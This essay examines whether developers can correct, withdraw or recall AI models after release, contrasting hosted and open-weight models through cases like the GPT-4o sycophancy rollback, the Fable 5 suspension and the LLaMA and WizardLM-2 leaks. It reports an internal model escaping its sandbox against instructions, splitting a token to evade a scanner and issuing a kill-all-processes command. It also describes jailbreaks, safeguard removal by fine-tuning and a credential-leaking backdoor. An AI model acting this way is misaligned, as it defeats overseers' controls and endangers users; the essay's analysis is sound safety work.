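# Open-weight release and the promise of correction in iterative deployment

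## Downloadable weights, hosted models and the idea of iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI systems step by step, so that developers and society can learn from each release and adjust before the next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the company most closely associated with the idea, and it keeps its flagship models on its own and its partners' machines. Other developers, including Meta, have published models as files that anyone may download. How much learning and correction remains possible with downloadable models is an open question.

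Suppose a developer releases a chat model on a Monday, and on Tuesday an outside tester finds that it often encourages users who describe despair to hurt themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a real case like this, in which outside evaluators found excessive sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of truth) and encouragement of self-harm only after release.

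When a developer finds a flaw in a model that runs only on its own machines, it can quickly put a filter in front of the model, disable the affected feature, or restore the previous version for every user at once, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. Users don't have to do anything. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can take down the file, publish a corrected one and issue a warning, but copies already downloaded will keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an update to such a model helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

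### What a download contains

A language model turns input text into output text through a long series of arithmetic operations, and most of the numbers in those operations are its weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its code, training data and licence are also open. A hosted model runs only on machines that its developer or the developer's partners control, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

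Someone who can download a model's weights may not have the hardware to run it. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the model on one's own hardware takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 8 if each weight is rounded to a single byte. The chips alone cost about $200,000 to $300,000. Few individuals will pay that, but they can rent chips in the cloud, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. Other companies also host Llama and sell access to it. These companies can install a corrected version for their own customers, but Meta has no technical means of doing so.

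The permanence of a download is also part of its appeal. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model locally keep their data private and always get the same version, whereas a model behind an API can change without notice. A hospital that has spent months testing one version has good reason to want the same version next year. But this permanence also makes a recall (ending the use of copies already in circulation) hard.

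Users also share and modify downloaded models. One way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further, usually on a small and specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning can change what the model can do and what it refuses to do, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts and a games studio on dialogue, and each would then have weights that differ from those the developer released. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the law firm's contract model remains uncorrected until the firm learns of the new version and repeats its fine-tuning on it.

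### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and because training changes the weights, this behavior is copied along with them. They also build system safeguards around hosted models: input and output filters, account checks, limits on how fast customers can send requests, and monitoring. A provider that sees signs of misuse can block the account at any time.

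Publishing the weights affects these protections differently. Users can run the model without the system safeguards. A developer may publish a content filter with the model, and honest users may welcome it, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats disabling such a filter as trivial. The refusals come with the weights, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a hosted one because users can train them away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. On that view, developers can at most make removing safeguards more laborious.

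Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* classes this as an accident risk. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, for example, may make it less guarded without noticing.

Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models through an API, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that this too can override the models' guardrails. But the provider still runs the fine-tuned model and can switch it off, which a developer cannot do once a user has downloaded the weights.

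### OpenAI's doctrine from 2020 to 2025

In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages that ended with the full weights. In June 2020 it instead offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API, at first to a limited group of approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict all the uses, widening access gradually seemed safer than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

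The third reason on that list may be a cover for the first, which is revenue. The point about access holds whatever the motive, because it follows from where the model runs.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described what the company had learned from watching customers. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spamming for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also expected propagandists to want long articles, so it capped the length of the text that the model could generate. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI could impose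 the cap, and correct its guess by observing misuse, only because it ran the model. A footnote says that the lessons apply most directly to deployment through an API, though OpenAI expected some of them to help people considering an open release.

By 2023 OpenAI had turned this experience into a principle. It wrote that year that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", however much a developer tests, so making AI safer has to include learning from real use. OpenAI (2024) repeated the passage in a comment to the NTIA, the US government agency then consulting on open weights, and described iterative deployment as gradually putting more capable AI into people's hands and helping society adjust to it.

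The comment credits both product releases and weight releases with the benefits of iterative deployment, but its best evidence of correction comes from hosted models. OpenAI and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the comment says, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. For a future open-weight model with severe risks, the comment therefore proposes a different remedy, making the surrounding world more resilient. For example, operators of critical infrastructure might get early access to strengthen their defences, and companies that synthesise DNA might screen their orders better.

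OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest statement of iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive in a single leap from toy problems to world-changing power. In that discontinuous world, a developer can only practice for AGI, by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a continuous world, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A developer in that world makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps with safety.

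The statement qualifies this strong conclusion in two places. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it adds that a developer who wants to share the weights of a highly capable model should first consider how a malicious party could modify it, including by fine-tuning.

### Two promises

Together, these texts promise that developers can correct the model and that society will have time to adjust. The two promises depend on different things, though they are easy to confuse.

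Correction is a loop in which the developer limits who is exposed to the model, observes how they use it, diagnoses what goes wrong, repairs or withdraws the model, and applies the lessons to the next release. Correcting the model can mean repairing the version people use today or building a better successor. OpenAI's 2020 wording, about adjusting access, concerns the version in use, while its 2025 wording, about learning from the current system, concerns the successor. A developer that publishes weights can still build a better successor, because users and researchers will report faults in the old model. But it can no longer repair the copies that have already been downloaded, which in the case of the Monday release are the ones people in despair are using.

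How well society adjusts to new models depends more on the pace of releases than on whether the developer controls the copies. Schools and banks can get used to an open-weight model much as they get used to a hosted one, and they can study it more closely. If a release turns out to be too large a step, a company that hosts the model can withdraw it and give everyone more time. Once the weights are public, people have to adjust while the model remains in use.

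### One shot or many

Some writers on AI risk deny that learning by deployment can work where it matters most. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His single-shot premise, set out in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, is that the first critical attempt to align a powerful AI, meaning to make it pursue what its makers intend, must succeed. An attempt is critical when the system is so capable that everyone dies if it is misaligned. People can learn from errors before that point, but nobody would survive a failed critical attempt to try again.

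In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems can teach us something. He compares the situation to a start-up that can try many shoe designs but has only one chance to survive as a company. He worries that the lessons may not transfer, much as watching how somebody handles ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. Any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that could not, and that is the difference that matters.

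Yudkowsky also describes how NASA lost the ability to correct its Viking 1 lander, which was built to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to improve the way the battery discharged, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No later update could reach the lander. Yudkowsky's example is about superintelligence, but it fits open weights rather well, except that a developer that publishes weights never has a way to update the copies it does not run. The comparison understates the problem with open weights in one respect, since the stranded lander harmed nobody, while a faulty model stays in use and could do harm.

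Optimists reply that developers improve AI systems over many deployments and will go on doing so. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a careful version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written partly in response to *AGI Ruin*. He accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn from earlier experiments and failures, and he expects ordinary research and development to provide a good deal of useful feedback. He is concerned that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

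Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that humanity gets only one chance at the real test. Collier replies that we will get more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. Her evidence includes Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious for a jealous outburst at a journalist. Developers have since found techniques that work reasonably well against such behaviour, and it is now extremely rare among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Collier grants that the same techniques may fail on more capable systems.

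The two sides are partly counting different things. In the discussion around *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to Collier's review, one participant suspected that the crux was whether gradual progress implies having more than one shot. Defenders of the book count only attempts involving a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, while optimists count deployments. The defenders regard a weaker system that tries and fails as a possible source of lessons. Counting deployments answers the one-shot premise only if those lessons carry over to the system that matters and people can survive and correct the failures along the way. Sydney met the second condition easily because the chatbot ran on servers that Microsoft could change.

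## How correction after release works on hosted models

Each of the six steps in the correction loop depends on the developer, and hosting the model makes every step possible or at least easier.

| Step | What the developer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exposure | Opens the model to staff, testers or a small share of users first | Accounts, and a way to send different users to different versions |
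| Observe | Watches how people use the model and collects complaints | Logs of requests and answers, automated monitoring, a channel for reports |
| Diagnose | Traces a fault to a change in training, a missing test or a group of abusers | Logs that last long enough to study, training records, a way to link accounts |
| Repair | Changes the model's instructions, adds a filter or retrains it | Control of the running version |
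| Withdraw | Closes an account, restores an earlier version or switches the model off | Control of accounts and servers, and a saved earlier version |
| Carry lessons forward | Turns the fault into a test for the next release | A launch process in which a failed test can stop a release |

Developers need logs to observe and diagnose problems with a hosted model, but many customers would rather leave none. Some use hosted models under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their conversations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this requirement has real downsides with customers, but the company wanted the data to study and counter jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.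 A developer that keeps no logs can still switch off a hosted model, but it will have trouble knowing when it should.

### What a developer can take back

Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. The provider can cut off the fraudster's access to the model by closing the account. It can also add a filter or retrain the model so that the same request fails next time. But it cannot take back emails already sent or passwords already stolen.

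Companies use words like "rollback" and "disruption" for all sorts of corrections, which makes it easy to confuse access, behaviour and consequences. Hosting gives a developer control over only access and behaviour. The value of that control depends on how fast the developer acts and how much harm people can do in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a quick repair. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

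OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, and this softened the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch. The fault lasted about five days from first rollout to full rollback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used the product each week.

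Finding the cause took longer. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score that steers training towards some answers over others) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

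Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. This limited exposure did not help, because the group seemed to like the update. Automated tests looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it decided to launch based on the users' approval. It has since called this the wrong decision.

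OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well on such a test, however large the trial is. A small trial protects the wider public only if the testers measure the behavior that goes wrong.

Users did much of the observing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports, before the rollback, of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, so the complaints were part of the correction process. But users could only complain after the update had reached the public, and a fault that they enjoy or don't notice would produce fewer complaints.

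OpenAI then changed its launch process. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to block launches over problems of personality and reliability, and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It also said it had underestimated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The rollback protected people who asked for advice afterwards, but it did nothing for anyone who had quit a job or broken with a relative over the weekend because the faulty version encouraged them to.

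### The pause of a long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI caught a different set of faults in a model while only its own staff had access to it. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when staff used it.

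In one incident, OpenAI's staff had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest rules, which ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one and submitted its entry.

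In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole string. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a workaround because each step may look acceptable on its own.

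OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, and trained this one to retain them better. A new monitor tracks the whole session and can halt it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out. The low severity rating seems generous, since it was the timeout that prevented the harm. The replays also could not reproduce the original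 conditions exactly.

OpenAI restored limited internal access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It does not say how long the pause lasted. The case is still good evidence for correcting a model early, because withdrawing this one inconvenienced some employees and OpenAI could repair it without rushing. Withdrawing ChatGPT's default model would have affected hundreds of millions of people.

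Even so, OpenAI could not fully undo the leak. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. The leaked method was a better way to train a small model and harmed nobody, but closing the page would have come just as late if the model had posted something dangerous.

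### Banning users who come back

A provider can also ban people who misuse a model without changing the model itself. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft cut off five groups of hackers, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, fix code, research satellite communications and draft text for phishing, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Much of this looks like ordinary office work, so logs of single requests would probably not have been enough to identify the groups. OpenAI identified them with information from Microsoft, whose *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) covers the same investigation.

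Microsoft said that all the groups' AI accounts and assets had been shut down (Fortune, 2024), but OpenAI acknowledged that it would not stop every case of misuse. OpenAI also judged that GPT-4 gave such hackers little beyond what other tools already offered, so the bans are better evidence of what a provider can do than of serious harm prevented.

Providers now ban accounts on a very large scale. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million between July and December 2025. Banning an account takes little effort, but a determined user may also need little effort to open a new one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows what happens when such users return.

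The report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, and the same research could also help develop vaccines or medicines. In May 2026 a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocked a grant application for work on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The research, planned at a military institute, aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades the immune system.

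Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide its origin and used a service with zero data retention to hide its contents. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and notified governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

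The operator had also arranged to send another company's model any requests that Claude would refuse, and after the bans it extended this to more permissive models in general. Claude wrote much of the code. The investigation and the ban had both worked, but the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers Anthropic had already placed on its stronger models probably mattered more than the ban. They blocked this kind of work, so the researcher could use only two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that their help was mostly clerical.

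Even detection that takes days instead of weeks can be too slow. One reseller relayed requests from more than a dozen customers, one of whom used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to vet users before they get access, which suggests that detecting and correcting misuse after release isn't enough for those capabilities.

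### Harm that outlasts the account

Some people Anthropic banned in 2026 had already built what they wanted. A subscriber who was probably a consultant in Bamako used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and runs on the service's own machines with a local language model. Anthropic closed the account, which ended the subscriber's use of Claude for further design work, but it says the ban did not stop the deployment.

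In other cases, victims were harmed before anyone intervened. Attackers used one stolen API key, the credential that lets a program use a hosted model, for about three weeks to target more organisations. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. In a two-week window in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 users. Each exchange looked like ordinary roleplay, so Anthropic could detect the scheme only by connecting the accounts, after the conversations had taken place.

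Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes even the model's abilities hard to take back. Companies often use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own systems. Anthropic says that seven laboratories based in China have used networks of fake accounts to distill Claude without permission since its first disclosure in February. Closing those accounts stops the collection of new answers but does not change models already trained on the old ones, and Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to such models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but others can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities even when its weights stay private.

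### The suspension of Fable 5

The largest withdrawal of a hosted model so far began with a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

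The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed from the start that it concerned a jailbreak, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and then imposed export controls. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* gives the same cause but takes it from Anthropic's post, so most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company the order targeted.

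Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people, though nobody had copies to recall and the company only had to withdraw access. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak's marginal risk (the risk it added to what people could already do with other tools) was close to zero, and the suspension did little for safety. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

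Anthropic made the repair without a new model by training a better classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The system sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. According to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

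The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, a common side effect of quick fixes. Such blocking can hinder defenders. After OpenAI agents hacked into its servers, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the work.

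Users have reasons to resist a correction. The people in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the flattering GPT-4o, so the rollback presumably took away something that some of them preferred. The objection to withdrawing Fable 5 was more practical, since businesses lost a tool overnight for reasons unrelated to them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* described the technology world as scrambling. As people build more of their work on a model, switching it off does more damage, and a developer or government will need stronger evidence before doing so. That could delay a withdrawal even when the model can be switched off immediately.

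Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told businesses to treat access to such models as conditional infrastructure. He pointed out that renting the same model through several cloud companies would not have helped, because the order applied to the model's developer. A model running on their own machines would have kept working, but it would also have remained vulnerable to the jailbreak.

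## What can still be withdrawn, repaired or observed once weights are downloaded

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor use of that copy, limit the rate of requests, revoke access or update the safeguards. The developer keeps these powers over any copy it runs itself, and companies that host other developers' models have similar powers over the copies they run, so how much correction remains possible depends on where each copy runs.

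| | On the developer's servers | On another company's servers | On a user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The host can stop offering it | The user has to delete it |
| Repair | The developer installs a new version for everyone | The host can install a new version for its customers | The user has to hear of the new version and install it |
| Rate limits | The developer sets them | The host sets them | Only the hardware limits use |
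| Monitoring | The developer can keep logs | The host can keep logs but need not share them | Only the user can keep logs |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model, and that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Companies have tried several times since 2023 to take a model out of circulation, which provides a good test of the claim about rollback.

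### Attempts to take a model back

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how somebody posted a link to the complete package on the message board 4chan a week later, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

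Meta sent takedown notices to websites over its LLaMA model. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice naming one repository, or project folder, called llama-dl. Meta claimed that all or most of the repository's forks, the copies other users had made, also infringed its rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. But the notice could not remove the torrents, and CyberScoop had reported earlier that month that the model was easy to download through several of them.

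A user can also contest a takedown. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner takes legal action, so a developer that wants the files to stay down may have to sue.

Another Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, may have leaked in July 2024, the day before its release. GenAI360's launch-day newsletter, *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, says the model had "allegedly" appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* reports that the Hugging Face repository disappeared, apparently because its owner had failed to make it private in time. A GitHub repository disappeared too, but archived download links still pointed to about 764 gigabytes of files, roughly the right size for the full model. Neither account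 proves that the files were genuine, and Meta published the weights on July 23 anyway. But if a last-minute test had persuaded Meta to cancel the launch, a genuine leak would have made the cancellation much less useful.

Microsoft's removal of WizardLM-2 is a cleaner test, because Microsoft published the model deliberately and then changed its mind. Its researchers released WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised the next day. Android Authority reported that the team had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well, and had accidentally skipped toxicity testing. As a safeguard, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to a press report relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

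Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B spread within a few hours. Several people downloaded it and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A commercial host had also begun to offer it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had built it by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, so even a perfect withdrawal would have removed only what Microsoft had added.

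By April 26, a user was collecting links to copies of the deleted WizardLM models. *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) warned that nobody had checked whether these copies matched the originals. When a developer takes down the official page, people who still want the model turn to strangers for it, and a stranger can tamper with the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that, in an experiment, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model handed over the project's credentials. A developer that withdraws a model could reduce this danger by leaving a cryptographic signature online so that holders can check whether their file is the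 original.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, has outlasted two attempts to remove it. When Runway published it on Hugging Face, Stability AI requested a takedown, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c opened a discussion for Hugging Face, titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*. There, Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI dropped the request. One commenter quoted the model's licence, which gives users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute it. Meta could send takedown notices about LLaMA because it had never given the public such a right. A developer that releases a model under a similar licence and later regrets it may have no copyright claim against people who keep sharing the model within the licence's terms.

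The original Stable Diffusion v1.5 page later disappeared, and muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, alerted anyone using the model after August 2024. The removal was a nuisance for most people. One user who wanted to train the model on new images got an error message and took it for a licensing problem (aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Someone replied with the address of another repository holding the same content. Software that relied on the old page could also break, but Nair, in advice for affected developers, said that loading the model should still work for anyone who had saved it locally. More than a year after the removal, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed 2.36 million downloads for the community copy.

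Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented criminal allegations against her and links to fake news articles to support them. According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google announced on October 31, 2025 that "to prevent confusion" it would take Gemma off AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. It kept Gemma on its API. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* points out that people could still download the weights and run them locally.

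Senator Marsha Blackburn considered the removal inadequate. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, describes a letter in which she objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications and said that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have shut down the copies on its own servers, but not the downloaded ones. The removal probably achieved Google's aim of keeping the general public from treating a developer's tool as a source of facts, but it did not achieve the containment Blackburn had asked for.

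In the LLaMA, WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion and Gemma cases, anyone who wanted the weights could still get them after the removal. But these are famous models, which people are more likely to copy. In a comment quoted in the NTIA's report on open weights, GitHub argued that most of what people post online stays obscure, and that files become widely available only when people can find and share them on large platforms. Some unpopular models have probably vanished completely after their developers deleted them, without any press coverage. Bengio and colleagues are right that no developer can guarantee a complete withdrawal, but one may still happen when hardly anyone has noticed the model.

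### How many copies would survive a good recall

Suppose that 10,000 people hold a faulty model, that the developer asks them all to delete it, and that each does so with a probability of 99.9%. No real recall is likely to go so well. The expected number of copies left is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

If the holders decide independently of one another, the chance that no copy survives is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

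or about 0.005%. For even a 50% chance of a complete recall, each holder would have to delete with a probability of about 99.993%. And 10,000 is a small number of holders. If Blackburn's figure of 200 million for Gemma is right, the same 99.9% would leave 200,000 copies.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since people talk to each other and employees follow the same company orders. Without it, the expected number of survivors is still ten, but the chance of a complete recall can change. In the extreme case, there is a 99.9% chance that all the holders delete, making the recall complete, and a 0.1% chance that none of them do. Such unanimity is plausible inside one company or among a few vetted research partners, but it's hard to imagine among anonymous strangers, some of whom may want the model for the ability that led to its withdrawal.

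Withdrawing downloaded weights, like recalling cars or toasters, depends on the people who have them. But unlike a car or a toaster, a single remaining copy of the weights can be duplicated thousands of times. The number of copies of WizardLM-2 grew again within hours of its withdrawal.

If ten of 10,000 copies survive a recall, whether they matter depends on how the model does harm. If a chatbot encourages people in despair to hurt themselves, and each copy serves about the same number of people, deleting 99.9% of the copies prevents about 99.9% of the future harm, so the recall is well worth the trouble. But if a model can help one malicious expert make a dangerous virus, and that expert keeps a copy, it makes little difference that 9,990 others have deleted theirs. Critics who call open release irreversible usually have cases like the virus in mind, and defenders can fairly reply that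 many faults are more like the chatbot's. A developer should know which kind of fault its model has before deciding that a recall is pointless.

### Model hubs and commercial hosts

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from such a site significantly hinders many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

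Deletions by Civitai, a hub for image models, give some evidence of how high this barrier is. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to research cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then moved models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face and shared a program that transferred them in batches. If all 5,000 models in the headline came from the 50,000 that Civitai deleted, about a tenth reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share may be higher, since a reporter may not find every model, and others may have gone to different sites or stayed on people's disks. Still, many of the deleted models apparently became harder to get, even though users had a program for transferring them.

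Hubs also enforce their rules unevenly. Hugging Face took down several models that generated videos or audio of China's president, Xi Jinping, singing, and one of its co-founders cited its rule against impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site left up models that did essentially the same with President Biden. A developer that relies on hubs to withdraw a dangerous model depends on their judgement and attention.

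Some developers bypass hubs when they first release a model. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, and the NTIA notes that this method makes it hard for any single party to control distribution. Nobody can later withdraw such a release by asking one website to delete it.

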